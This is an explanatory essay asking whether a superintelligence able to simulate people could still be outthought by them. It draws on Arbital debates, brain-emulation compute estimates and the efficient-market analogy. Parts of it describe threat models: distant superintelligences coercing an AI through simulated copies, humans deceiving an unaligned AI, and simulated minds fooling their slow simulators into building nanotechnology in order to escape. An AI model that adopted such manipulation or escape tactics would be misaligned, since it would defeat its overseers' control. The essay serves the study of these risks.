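# Could a superintelligence able to simulate humans still be outthought by them on particular questions?

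## What does it mean to simulate people, and to be outthought by them?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human thinking, either in every intellectual activity or in virtually all the domains people care about. Writers on the dangers of AI usually assume that such a system would also understand humans in detail. The short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) lists persuading and manipulating among the things it would be extremely good at, and manipulating people that well would seem to require some working model of how they think. Yet some proposals for surviving alongside a superintelligence depend on a person having noticed something that the system has not, such as a safeguard it will never think to get around. Whether these two views are compatible depends a good deal on what "simulate" and "outthink" mean, and people use both words loosely.

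### An exchange on Arbital

The conflict surfaced in a comment thread on Arbital, a wiki where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about problems in AI alignment, the work of building AI systems that it would be a good idea to run. Yudkowsky's page *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, last updated in 2016, describes an odd way to attack an AI. Suppose an AI is built to care about what its programmers want, and it identifies the programmers as whatever causes the keystrokes it receives. Suppose it also believes that a distant superintelligence is running a great many copies of it. It cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, but because there are far more copies, it concludes that it is probably one of them. It then decides that the most likely cause of its keystrokes is the distant superintelligence, which can therefore control what the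 AI believes its programmers want.

The harm comes from the local AI's own model of the distant one, without any signal passing between them, so an AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would be immune. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that, for anything short of a fully autonomous system, designers should try to stop the AI from thinking about them at all, and perhaps add alarms that go off if it starts. The companion page, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, likewise says to design the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". It also says this would be difficult, because a sufficiently advanced AI would take up the subject naturally, for instance while considering why humans have seen no sign of alien life.

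A commenter on Arbital, almost certainly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replied that if humans can come up with such scenarios, trying to keep a sophisticated AI from thinking about them looks "pretty futile". The commenter also objected to the name "Christiano's hack" and worried about "having my name on it". The revision history on LessWrong shows that the page originally used that name and credited Christiano with noticing the problem. A copy of the companion page, *distant SIs*, also has his name and Yudkowsky's above a closely related argument.

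Yudkowsky could have answered that he was proposing to keep the AI from thinking about a subject, not betting that it would be too unintelligent to think of it. In the argument on the companion page, he describes an AI that uses only a fraction of its great cognitive power because of how its designers set its preferences. Such an AI might be able to have the thought but never have it. Christiano doubted that powerful systems would naturally work this way. He argued that an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think. He was more hopeful about making the thought harmless, since an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should learn that it isn't in one. The reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, was that this works only against false beliefs, and a superintelligence with abundant computing power could make the belief true by actually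 running the copies.

Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that a friendly AI might reverse the trick and use simulations to influence an unfriendly one. A later post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a human version of the idea against Nate Soares's argument that it could not work. Yudkowsky's safeguard fails once the AI has the thought, whereas Nelson's manipulation has no effect unless it does. So a human plan against a superintelligence need not depend on the superintelligence having missed something, and it is worth checking whether each plan does.

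### Three claims

Without the aliens, the disagreement comes down to three claims:

1. The system can model people almost completely.
2. Whatever people can think of, a good enough model of them can produce.
3. People will think of something that the system misses.

Any two of these claims are consistent with each other. Claims 1 and 2 amount to the dominance argument that anyone who can simulate you can do at least as well as you on any question, by running the simulation and using its answer. If claim 3 is also true, there is some idea the system could reach that is missing from its thinking.

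That isn't a contradiction, because a system can be able to produce an idea without actually producing it. It might not have run the right simulation, it might lack the fact that set the person thinking, or its designers might have steered it away, as Yudkowsky wanted. But anyone who asserts claim 3 about a system that supposedly satisfies claim 1 needs to give an explanation of this kind. "People are creative" isn't one, since a model of people would include their creativity. In his remark, Christiano is in effect asking for that explanation.

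### Simulating a plumber

The strength of the first two claims depends on the kind of simulation. Suppose a plumber, Rosa, visits a flat where the pipes knock at night. She listens, checks the pressure, and after twenty minutes asks whether the upstairs neighbour runs a washing machine late. The neighbour does, and the pipe bangs each time the machine stops filling and its valve snaps shut.

An *emulation* of Rosa is a running copy of her particular brain, detailed enough to behave as she would. Bostrom sketches how one might scan a brain in slices, assemble a three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections, and run the map on a large computer using models of how the basic parts work. If the emulation is in the flat and hears the same sounds, it should ask about the washing machine, because whatever happened in Rosa's head happens again. The people running it don't need to know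 anything about plumbing, but they do need to give it the information Rosa had. If they give it a written description that leaves out the time of night, it may fail to find the answer, just as Rosa might have.

A *predictive model* of Rosa forecasts what she will say or do without reproducing how her brain does it. A model built from her old invoices might correctly forecast that she will arrive ten minutes late, stay under an hour and fix the problem, but its owner would still have no idea why the pipes knock. To forecast her actual words, a finer model would have to produce "washing machine", drawing either on many similar visits in its data or on its own grasp of plumbing. So a predictive model yields a person's ideas only if its forecasts are detailed enough to include them.

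*Imitation* means producing output of the kind a person would produce. A good imitation of Rosa talks about worn washers and air in the line, in the right tone of voice, but may or may not think of the neighbour. An old example is the program ELIZA, which Bostrom (2014) cites in *Superintelligence* to show how a computer could impersonate a psychotherapist. ELIZA worked largely by turning the user's own sentences back into questions, so it could sound like a therapist for a while without understanding the patient.

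These categories overlap at the extreme, since an imitation of Rosa that nobody could ever catch out, on any job, would have to predict her very well. Researchers have also used "simulate" to mean reproducing an ability rather than a particular person. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many regard as the start of AI as a field, contains the conjecture that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to "simulate it". A program that diagnoses knocking pipes better than Rosa simulates plumbing skill in this sense, and it may contain nothing that resembles her. Such a program could have all her ideas about pipes without modelling her, but the dominance argument would not explain why.

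The Arbital page mixes these meanings without much comment. The distant superintelligence *simulates copies* of an AI, which is running software and close to emulation. The local AI *models* its programmers to work out what they really wanted, which sounds more like prediction. Simulation in the strong sense is easier for software than for people, because people have no file to copy. The reply to Christiano in the same thread calls simulating an early AI "extremely cheap" for a superintelligence.

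This matters because claims 1 and 2 are each most plausible under a different reading. A superintelligence would plausibly have excellent predictive models of people, based on all they have written and done, and an emulation of a person would plausibly have that person's ideas. But an argument that relies on prediction for claim 1 and emulation for claim 2 doesn't show that any single system satisfies both.

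### Ways to outthink someone

Outthinking another party means reaching a better answer or plan than theirs on a given question or in a contest. People also use the word to mean having an idea that never occurs to the other party, and the Arbital exchange was about this second sense.

The simplest case is comparing a person's answer with the system's. In *Superintelligent*, a short reference page, Yudkowsky uses the example of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Even a superintelligence may not know the exact number, so a person who guesses could come closer by luck. Yudkowsky denies that a person could know beforehand which way the system will be wrong, for instance by reasoning that its answer will be ten per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the system knows that too. He calls a system whose errors people cannot predict in this way "epistemically efficient" relative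 to them. A lucky guess makes the person's answer better on that occasion, but it doesn't help them tell when to back their own answer over the system's.

In a contest, the best plan depends on what the opponent does, so a model of the opponent is far more useful than it is for counting atoms. Some contests also limit how much greater intelligence can help. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe always leads to a draw, so a superintelligence can't beat a careful human on the board, and the human can't beat it either. Yudkowsky adds that if the system badly wanted to win a real game, it might sabotage the other player. Whether the human "held their own" would then depend on whether actions outside the game count.

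The sabotage also illustrates the remaining case, in which no one has posed a question for both sides to answer. The person bent over the board may never have considered sabotage. Similarly, Rosa's rival, who knows more about valves than she does, could test valves all night and be right about every one without asking himself whether the washing machine might be the cause. If someone asked him directly, he'd probably say yes at once. A system with an emulation of Rosa would be in a similar position if nothing prompted it to send the emulation to the flat.

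However, an idea that the other side lacks may not be good enough to win. Yudkowsky makes a version of this point about people who believe they have found a better plan for a superintelligence than the one someone has attributed to it. Finding that plan gives them good reason to doubt that the system will follow the worse one, but weaker reason to expect it to follow theirs, because an even better option may exist that no human has foreseen.

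Popular accounts tend to blur these distinctions. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, describes several forms superintelligence might take and says that for Bostrom's purposes the form hardly matters "as long as the AI can outthink people". A system could fit that description by giving better answers on nearly everything and winning nearly every contest, even if some person had a thought that it had not.

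### What the definitions allow

Under the oldest definition, a system that people can outthink is not a superintelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965, quoted in Bostrom) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Spotting what others have overlooked and finding flaws in a plan are both intellectual activities. A machine that people could beat at either would not be ultraintelligent, so Claim 3 is false of Good's machine by definition.

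Taken literally, Good's definition is too strong, because nothing can far surpass a competent adult at tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky treats Good's concept as the same as his own but defines it more carefully, as something that in every cognitive domain is either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least optimal. Claim 3 is no more compatible with this definition than with Good's.

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This argument requires the machine to surpass people only at designing machines, not at "all" intellectual activities. It could be worse than people at many other things when the process begins.

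Settling the question by definition also leaves open whether a particular machine meets the definition. If one person catches one oversight, Good's term no longer applies to the system, but the system is exactly as capable as it was the day before. Koch points out that an AI need not be "supersmart" to threaten humanity, and Yudkowsky expects many or most alignment problems to appear first in systems short of full superintelligence. Somebody worried about a particular machine therefore can't infer from the definition that people will find no gaps in it unless they first show that the machine meets the definition.

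Bostrom's wording is looser than Good's. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with Bostrom, starts from the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, which requires an intellect to be far better than humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". In a 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote "every significant cognitive domain", which is closer to Good. Wilks (2019), in a critical lecture, quotes another of Bostrom's versions, in which superintelligences outperform the best human minds across "many very general cognitive domains", and reports that Bostrom concedes the vagueness. Wilks observes that the definition needs some phrase about many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

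Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for a few domains where people remain as good or better. His definition also compares performance in whole domains, so a superintelligence could greatly exceed people in every domain and still miss things on some questions that a person would catch. In the same way, a doctor can be a far better diagnostician than every colleague and still miss something that one of them would have caught. Good's "all the intellectual activities" can be read this way too, if an activity is something as broad as medicine. It excludes claim 3 only if spotting the particular oversight counts as an activity in its own right.

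*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a "quality" superintelligence as one that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". A "speed" superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A single person's mind sped up a thousandfold would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but it could still share that person's blind spots, which a second person might not have. A "collective" superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds working together, covers some of those gaps by including minds that think differently. Humans work in groups too, so the fair comparison is often between the system and everyone looking for its mistakes. Yudkowsky's standard is that a superintelligence's estimates should be efficient relative to every human *and* every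 human group.

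## If a system can simulate a person, does it have every idea that person would have?

An early statement of the dominance argument appears in the comments under *Dreams of AIXI*, a LessWrong post about what intelligence would look like with almost unlimited computing power. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that predicts the future by searching through the programs that would have produced its observations. A sceptical commenter asked the post's author what anyone would gain by knowing everything a chess program was going to do. The author replied that with a perfect simulation of the program and "just a few more lines of code" he would have a stronger one. He thought that someone who could accurately simulate less intelligent minds, including people, could similarly manipulate them "like chess pieces".

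He didn't write out the extra lines, but they could have the new program try every legal move on each turn and play each one out to the end of the game, using the copy for both sides. The program then makes the move that led to the best result. One of the moves it tries is the one the original would have made. So if the original always plays the same move in the same position, the new program can't do worse against it than the original would have done, and it does better whenever another move leads to a better result. This guarantee covers only games against the original, because a program that exploits one opponent's habits may be no stronger against anyone else.

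Applied to people, the argument has four steps:

1. The system can run a simulation that produces what a given person would produce in a given situation.
2. So it can get that person's answer to any question by putting the question to the simulation.
3. It can compare that answer with its own and use the better one.
4. So its answer is never worse than the person's, whoever the person is and whatever the question.

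If the system's own answer has quality s and the person's has quality p, the system ends up with the larger of s and p, which is at least p. That much is hard to dispute, but chess makes the steps leading up to it look easier than they are. The board shows the whole situation. A copy of a chess program costs no more to run than the original. The position is the question, the rules say who won, and nothing stops the player from making the move. With people, the argument needs five conditions that chess supplies for free:

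1. The system has enough data about the person and the person's situation.
2. It can afford the computing.
3. It puts the right question to the simulation.
4. It recognises the good answer.
5. It acts on that answer.

When one of these conditions fails, the dominance argument no longer guarantees a minimum level of performance. That doesn't show that the system performs badly, since it might still reach the idea by its own thinking.

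The sceptical commenter expected superintelligent systems to make little use of such simulations. He thought almost nobody would run a copy of an agent to see what it would do, because a causal model could predict the relevant behaviour with less computation. The author answered that no general shortcut exists, so the surest way to learn everything a complex program will do is to run it. The commenter was right about broad outcomes, and the author was right about details. You can often predict that a strong chess program will win without knowing any of its moves. But a person's new idea is exactly the sort of detail that a simpler model leaves out, so you could forecast that the engineers will think of something without knowing what it will be.

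### What a diary leaves out

Another LessWrong discussion was about an imagined AI that can reach the world only through a text terminal yet simulates the person at the other end. One commenter asked how it could do that, since a typed conversation doesn't seem to contain enough information, and doubted that superintelligence implies "being able to extrapolate anything from a tiny number of data points".

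*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) makes a similar point with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there wasn't one. The diary contains much less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain.

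By rough estimates, even a million-word diary would hold only a small fraction of what its writer remembers. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collects estimates of how much a brain stores. The lowest, which Landauer based on memory experiments, is about a billion bits for what a person remembers from a lifetime. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so the diary would hold perhaps five million bits, or half of one per cent of Landauer's figure. A record of every connection in the brain would be far larger, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8,000 terabytes for it.

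A superintelligence would get more out of the diary than a language model does. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people badly underestimate how much a powerful mind could infer from a little data. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit, because one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it can't convey anything about a quantity uncorrelated with it. But he thinks this limit is far above anything humans achieve.

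Most of what is in the head of Rosa, a plumber, is probably also in the heads of other plumbers, other speakers of her language and other primates, so a system that knows a lot about people in general can fill it in. The system seems to need data about Rosa only for what makes her different. But if something she saw at nineteen has left no trace in anything the system can observe, being cleverer won't help the system recover it, and the simulation will produce ideas that depend on it only by luck.

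One reply in the text-terminal discussion was that the AI could take over the world first and make its perfect simulations afterwards. Perhaps it could, but a human idea for preventing the takeover has to work before then, while the AI still has only the terminal.

Scanning a person's brain would remove the need to rely on the diary. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, distinguishes scanning a brain from understanding how brains work in general, and compares scanning to reading the weights of an artificial neural network. Nobody can do this for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and that the images took up 1.4 petabytes. Imaging an entire brain within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes. The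 method also requires slicing up a dead brain, so it could capture a person only as they were when they died, and could not capture the thoughts of someone still alive.

A superintelligence might well invent a better scanner. But until it has built one and scanned someone, it has to rely on predictive models of particular people, however much it knows about people in general.

### An overseer replaced by predictions of her

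In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how good such predictions would have to be. The page is about AI systems that carry out limited orders from people and can check with them along the way, which Bostrom calls genies. Christiano proposed a "pseudo-genie" that consults its overseer with only some small probability whenever a genie would consult her. Otherwise it predicts what she would say and carries on as if she had said it.

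His practical reason for this was that a genie that needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become unworkable, especially if that person needed help from other AI systems with their own overseers. His other reason is close to the dominance argument. People are useful to an AI where they have abilities it lacks, especially for reasoning about other people, so a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve actual humans.

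Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts inaccurately or if the real genie would have failed catastrophically too. His strong claim was that, with a sensible overseer, an inaccurate prediction causes catastrophe only if it "seems obviously and badly wrong". He thought most errors would be harmless. An AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that he wouldn't give it an order that predictably led to his death. He also thought a classifier could catch most of the instructions a person would object to if it flagged everything with even a 1 per cent chance of a vigorous objection. He granted that even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong.

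Yudkowsky (2015) mostly agreed with the weak claim, as long as a good prediction means one that is "really actually accurate" and not just reasonable given the data so far. To show the difference, he described ten barrels that a human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The human thinks this is an enormous mistake, because red is nothing like white, but it was the most sensible prediction the AI could make from its data.

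Taken literally, the barrels example is about facts the AI lacks about the person's surroundings. Yudkowsky meant it as a metaphor for questions on which two minds could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree, as they might about values. On such questions, the AI lacks a fact about the person. It can't work out either kind of fact by reasoning alone, and he took this to be the case for keeping humans involved.

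The example is a good objection to the strong claim, but the AI could still call the human, because it knows that it can't see into the barrels. After nine reds, a standard rule (add one to the count of reds and two to the count of barrels, then divide) gives a 10/11 chance of another red, so the AI should still put about 9 per cent on something else. If a mistake would be serious, that is reason enough to call her. Christiano's design, as he described it, calls her at random, and one that called her when it was unsure would do better. Yudkowsky's worry would then apply to barrels that the AI doesn't know exist.

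Yudkowsky's other example matters more for unusual ideas. Suppose the overseer would give an important warning at least once in a hundred rounds. On any single round, the best guess is that she won't give it, so a pseudo-genie that makes the best guess every time never predicts the warning. If her chance of giving it were 1 per cent on every round, independently, the real overseer would stay silent for all hundred rounds only about 37 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would predict the warning by the last round, and he pointed out that there might not be a last round.

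One partial fix is for the pseudo-genie to pick replies at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. The warning would then come up about as often as it should. Anyone who wants original ideas from a model of a person has to do something similar, because an idea that hardly anyone has is never the most likely thing for a person to say. But the system has to draw a great many replies to get a rare one.

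Yudkowsky thought an AI might be able to predict an overseer completely after examining a programmer's brain at the level of "molecular-nanotech" and committing "some amount of mindcrime", his term for wrongs done to minds inside a computer. For most genies (AIs that carry out orders) that people would want to build, he expected the predictions to be too inaccurate to replace the overseer.

### What an hour of thought costs

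These estimates usually count floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, talked to more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another starts from a part that existing programs can roughly imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He also considered the brain's energy budget and, briefly, its internal communication. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is probably enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹.

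These figures are for matching what a brain can do, not for copying a particular person, and they depend on having the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create.

The computing power needed to copy a person's brain depends on how much biological detail the copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates 10¹⁵ operations per second if modelling populations of neurons is enough, 10¹⁸ for individual neurons that fire, 10²² for the electrical behaviour of each neuron's compartments and 10²⁵ if metabolism matters too. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still quote the roadmap's full range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, because nobody has found out which details matter. They also describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It used about 14,000 graphics processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than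 real time, so an hour of brain activity took roughly three to five days. Lu and colleagues based its connections on coarse brain scans, and it isn't a copy of any particular person's mind.

A successful copy of a person might not do exactly what the person does. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system with a rule that determines its next state from its current state and input. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same internal rule. Under the strict version of this definition, a brain probably can't be simulated. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest error in the starting state would grow until the copy and the original behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's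 own noise. The copy's behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

Under that softer standard, a system that can simulate Rosa may not have every idea she would have. An emulation of her produces an afternoon she could have had, which may differ from the one she did have. This hardly matters with the knocking pipes, since she would think of the washing machine on most runs. But if she has an idea that would occur to her on only one run in a million, a single run of even an excellent emulation will almost certainly miss it. The system can run the emulation as many times as its computing power allows, but her rarest ideas may still not appear.

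### An idea that one person in ten million has

Suppose a person who thinks about a problem for an hour has a one in ten million chance, p, of having a particular idea. If a system simulates N people for an hour each, the chance that at least one of them has the idea is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. That is about 0.1 per cent for 10,000 people and about 63 per cent for ten million. Reaching 95 per cent takes about thirty million people.

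Ten million people thinking for an hour, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, use 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Zanichelli and colleagues give a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations per second for Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, when it had 100,000 chips. The table shows how long ten million simulated hours would take at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second.

| Level of detail | Operations per second, per person | Operations for the search | Time at 10²⁰ per second |
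|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| Firing neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 11 years |
| Electrical detail (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 3.6 × 10³² | 114,000 years |
| Metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10³⁵ | 114 million years |

Whether the search would take a few days or be hopeless depends on facts about the brain that nobody knows yet. Zanichelli and colleagues think that software which updates neurons only when something happens to them could cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, but the version with electrical detail would still take more than a thousand years. At that level of detail, even the small search, with its 0.1 per cent chance of success, would take over a century. A superintelligence would presumably have more than one cluster, but it would also have to divide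 them among more than one question.

The formula assumes that every simulated hour is an independent try at the problem. If the idea comes only to people who once worked on a fishing boat, simulating ten million accountants won't produce it. If it depends on a fact that nobody gave to the simulations, the chance of finding it is close to zero however many simulations the system runs.

However, an idea this rare is rare for real people too. A thousand researchers who each spend 2,000 hours a year on the problem have about an 18 per cent chance of finding it in a year. They would need five years to reach the 63 per cent chance that the cheapest search reaches in four days, so it would be odd to call this a weakness of the system. People's advantage is that eight billion of them are already thinking, at no extra cost, and only the one who finds the idea has to speak up. The system can't tell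 beforehand who that will be, so it can't save money by simulating only that person.

All these figures are for a system that finds ideas by waiting for simulated people to have them. A system that understood the problem better than people do might think of the idea directly, with a tiny fraction of the computation, as the sceptic in the *Dreams of AIXI* thread would have expected, but the dominance argument wouldn't explain how it did so.

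### Asking the right question

A simulation responds to the input it gets. *Dreams of AIXI* concedes that computing what a program would do under every possible input is infeasible, since the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. Twenty facts that a simulated person may or may not know make about a million combinations, each of which might prompt a different thought. Real people encounter their combinations in the course of their lives.

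The system doesn't have to try them all. It can tell a simulated engineer everything it knows and ask what it has overlooked. This takes little computation and would catch a great many oversights, including ones the system would never have thought to ask about specifically. It wouldn't produce Rosa's discovery if neither she nor the system had heard the pipes.

Some designs would also keep a system from consulting simulated people. Arbital describes "behaviorist genies", which their designers would prevent from modelling human minds in more than very limited ways, but which could still invent, say, nanotechnology. Such a system could be far better than people at engineering without ever consulting a simulated engineer.

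Long conversations are harder to simulate. Yudkowsky noted that the pseudo-genie's hundredth prediction is about an overseer who never actually took part in the previous ninety-nine exchanges. If the system leaves those exchanges out, the simulated overseer may answer differently from someone who remembers them. If it includes them, it is predicting how she would react to a history it made up, along with any early mistakes.

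### Running a mind without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom think it is entirely possible to emulate a brain by knowing all its parts and their interactions, without any insight into how these produce intelligence. Someone might therefore run an emulation of a great thinker without knowing what she was thinking.

*That Alien Message* takes this to an extreme. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half, and another message starts ten years later. Scientists work out that the messages are pictures from a universe with different physics, and that their own universe is probably a simulation on a computer there. The aliens who run it are slow and not very bright. Over half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens, humanity studies their psychology, pretends to be stupid, talks its way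 onto their equivalent of the internet, and tricks someone into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines, all without the aliens suspecting anything.

Yudkowsky wrote the story to suggest what an AI could do to us, with the humans standing in for the AI. It is also a counterexample to the simplest form of the dominance argument, because the aliens are simulating the humans who outthink them. The humans' whole world runs on the aliens' computer, so the aliens have all the data and are already doing the computation. But they don't know what to look for, probably couldn't follow it if they found it, and would react too late to stop the humans.

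The story is fiction, so it can show only that one condition could hold without the other. A company that builds a superintelligence is a plainer example, because it can run a second copy of the system. If being able to run a mind were enough to match it in any contest, the company would have nothing to fear from the first copy, and hardly anyone who worries about superintelligence would accept that. It's equally hard to see why being able to simulate people would be enough for a superintelligence to match them, unless it can also make sense of what the simulated people come up with.

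It probably could. The aliens are dimmer and slower than the minds they run, whereas a superintelligence would be smarter than the people it simulates and would have no trouble following a remark about a washing machine. Its problem would be sorting good suggestions from bad ones. Say each of the ten million simulated hours produces one suggestion that sounds worth trying, and the system's first check wrongly passes one bad suggestion in a thousand. About 10,000 bad suggestions would then get through, along with the good one if it is there.

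How serious this is depends on how easily the idea can be checked. A computer can check a mathematical proof mechanically, so it could discard bad proofs almost at once. To check a suggestion like "ask the upstairs neighbour", someone has to go and ask. If the idea is that a plan will fail in a way nobody has seen before, the only conclusive test may be to carry out the plan.

Even after the system picks out the right idea, it has to be able to use it. An AI limited to a text terminal may know exactly whom to ask but have no way to reach them. In a contest, it also has to be quick, because a good answer is useless if the person it is competing against has already acted.

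### Which conditions a superintelligence would probably meet

The computing needed to find ordinary ideas looks manageable. If one person in a hundred would think of something in an hour, simulating five hundred people for an hour each will almost certainly produce it. If simulating a person takes 10¹⁸ operations per simulated second, a cluster like Colossus could do this in five hours. At 10²², it would take just under six years. For ideas that only one person in ten million would have, whether the computing is manageable depends on how much detail a simulation needs.

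A superintelligence would probably also recognise a good answer wherever there is an easy way to test one, and act on it in time unless somebody had confined it or built it to hold back. It would probably ask the right question whenever someone had already raised it. To find questions that nobody had raised, it could ask simulated people what it had overlooked, which would uncover many of them but not necessarily all.

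A superintelligence is most likely to fail the condition of having enough data. It would know a great deal about people in general, but much less about what one particular person remembers or is looking at right now. The size of that gap depends partly on what it can measure, and some limits would remain even with unlimited computing. So a person who has an idea after thinking hard about public facts should assume that a superintelligence could have got it from a simulation, if it needed one. That assumption is much weaker if the idea came from something only that person has seen.

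## Why would anyone expect to find no usable mistakes in a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky thinks people are wrong to hope they can catch a superintelligence reasoning badly when it has all the information they have. His argument doesn't depend on the system simulating anyone. If you can predict that a superintelligence will make a particular mistake, you must have reached that prediction by some line of reasoning. A mind that reasons far better than you do should have already found the same line of reasoning and corrected the mistake.

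This is the reasoning behind epistemic efficiency. A system is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines this for a particular domain, along with a similar term for plans. A system is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you in a domain if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

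Neither definition requires the system to be right. The Sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ hydrogen atoms, so an estimate off by a billionth of one per cent would be wrong by about 10⁴⁶ atoms, though nobody could say whether it was too high or too low.

Both definitions also depend on who is looking for the errors. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with chess. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, is instrumentally efficient relative to most people. If he makes a move that looks bad to you, you've probably missed something. He isn't efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than he does and can find his mistakes.

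You can be better than someone without being efficient relative to them. A player who is moderately better than you will usually beat you but will sometimes make a blunder that you correctly spot. For efficiency, Yudkowsky and Soares require a gap so wide that when you think you see a mistake, you doubt your own analysis instead. So a system could be somewhat better than people at everything and still make mistakes they could use.

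### Beating the stock market

The term "efficient" comes from economics. The efficient market hypothesis, as Yudkowsky uses it, is the claim that hardly anyone can predict short-term changes in the prices of heavily traded assets. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario. But the people selling the shares have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had, the first hedge fund to find out would have bought shares, pushing up the price until there was no more profit to make from the discovery. The price may still prove badly wrong, but the uncle can't tell in which direction.

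"Direction" here means the average error, which can differ from the most likely error. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, points out that prices can rise on most days without giving anyone an easy profit. Suppose a share has a 90 per cent chance of rising by $1 tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance of falling by $9. If you predict a rise, you'll usually be right, but your average profit from buying is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $9, which is zero. Arbital has a similar warning about people who make steady money by selling options (contracts that can cost the seller a great deal if a price moves far enough), which Yudkowsky compares to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Someone who has been right against an AI nine times in a row may likewise have been making small gains while risking a large loss.

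Some people do beat the market. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from an investment in Bank of America, and some of Yudkowsky and Soares's friends made money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. The supplement accepts these cases and claims only that you can't beat the market on most stocks most of the time. If a superintelligence were exactly as efficient as the stock market, a few people would occasionally find a very valuable mistake.

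Arbital's comparison also concerns people who use public information. An accountant who knows about a loss that her company hasn't announced can predict a fall in its share price quite easily. A person who knows something the superintelligence doesn't could similarly predict one of its mistakes.

Markets are accurate because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. A single AI doesn't automatically have such a process, and companies lack one for their own decisions. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps when the company fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that investors had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because investors couldn't profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that companies aren't superintelligences, even large ones that employ many clever people.

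An AI's beliefs would resemble a share price only if something corrected them as reliably as traders correct prices. People who disagree with the AI can't move its beliefs by placing a bet. The AI would have to come up with their objections itself, either by simulating those people or by being better than they are at finding objections. The market comparison therefore shows that a system can be wrong without being exploitable, but not that a superintelligence would be such a system.

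It also covers only predictions. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get back a nuclear plant design at least as good as any a person could have proposed beforehand.

### Ultron's plan

Yudkowsky and Soares take their example of a plan from the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Its villain is a supposedly brilliant AI whose goal is world peace, and it decides that the surest way to achieve this is to get rid of people. It uses rockets to lift a city into the sky to drop it like a meteor, and guards the city with flying robots that the heroes can defeat by punching.

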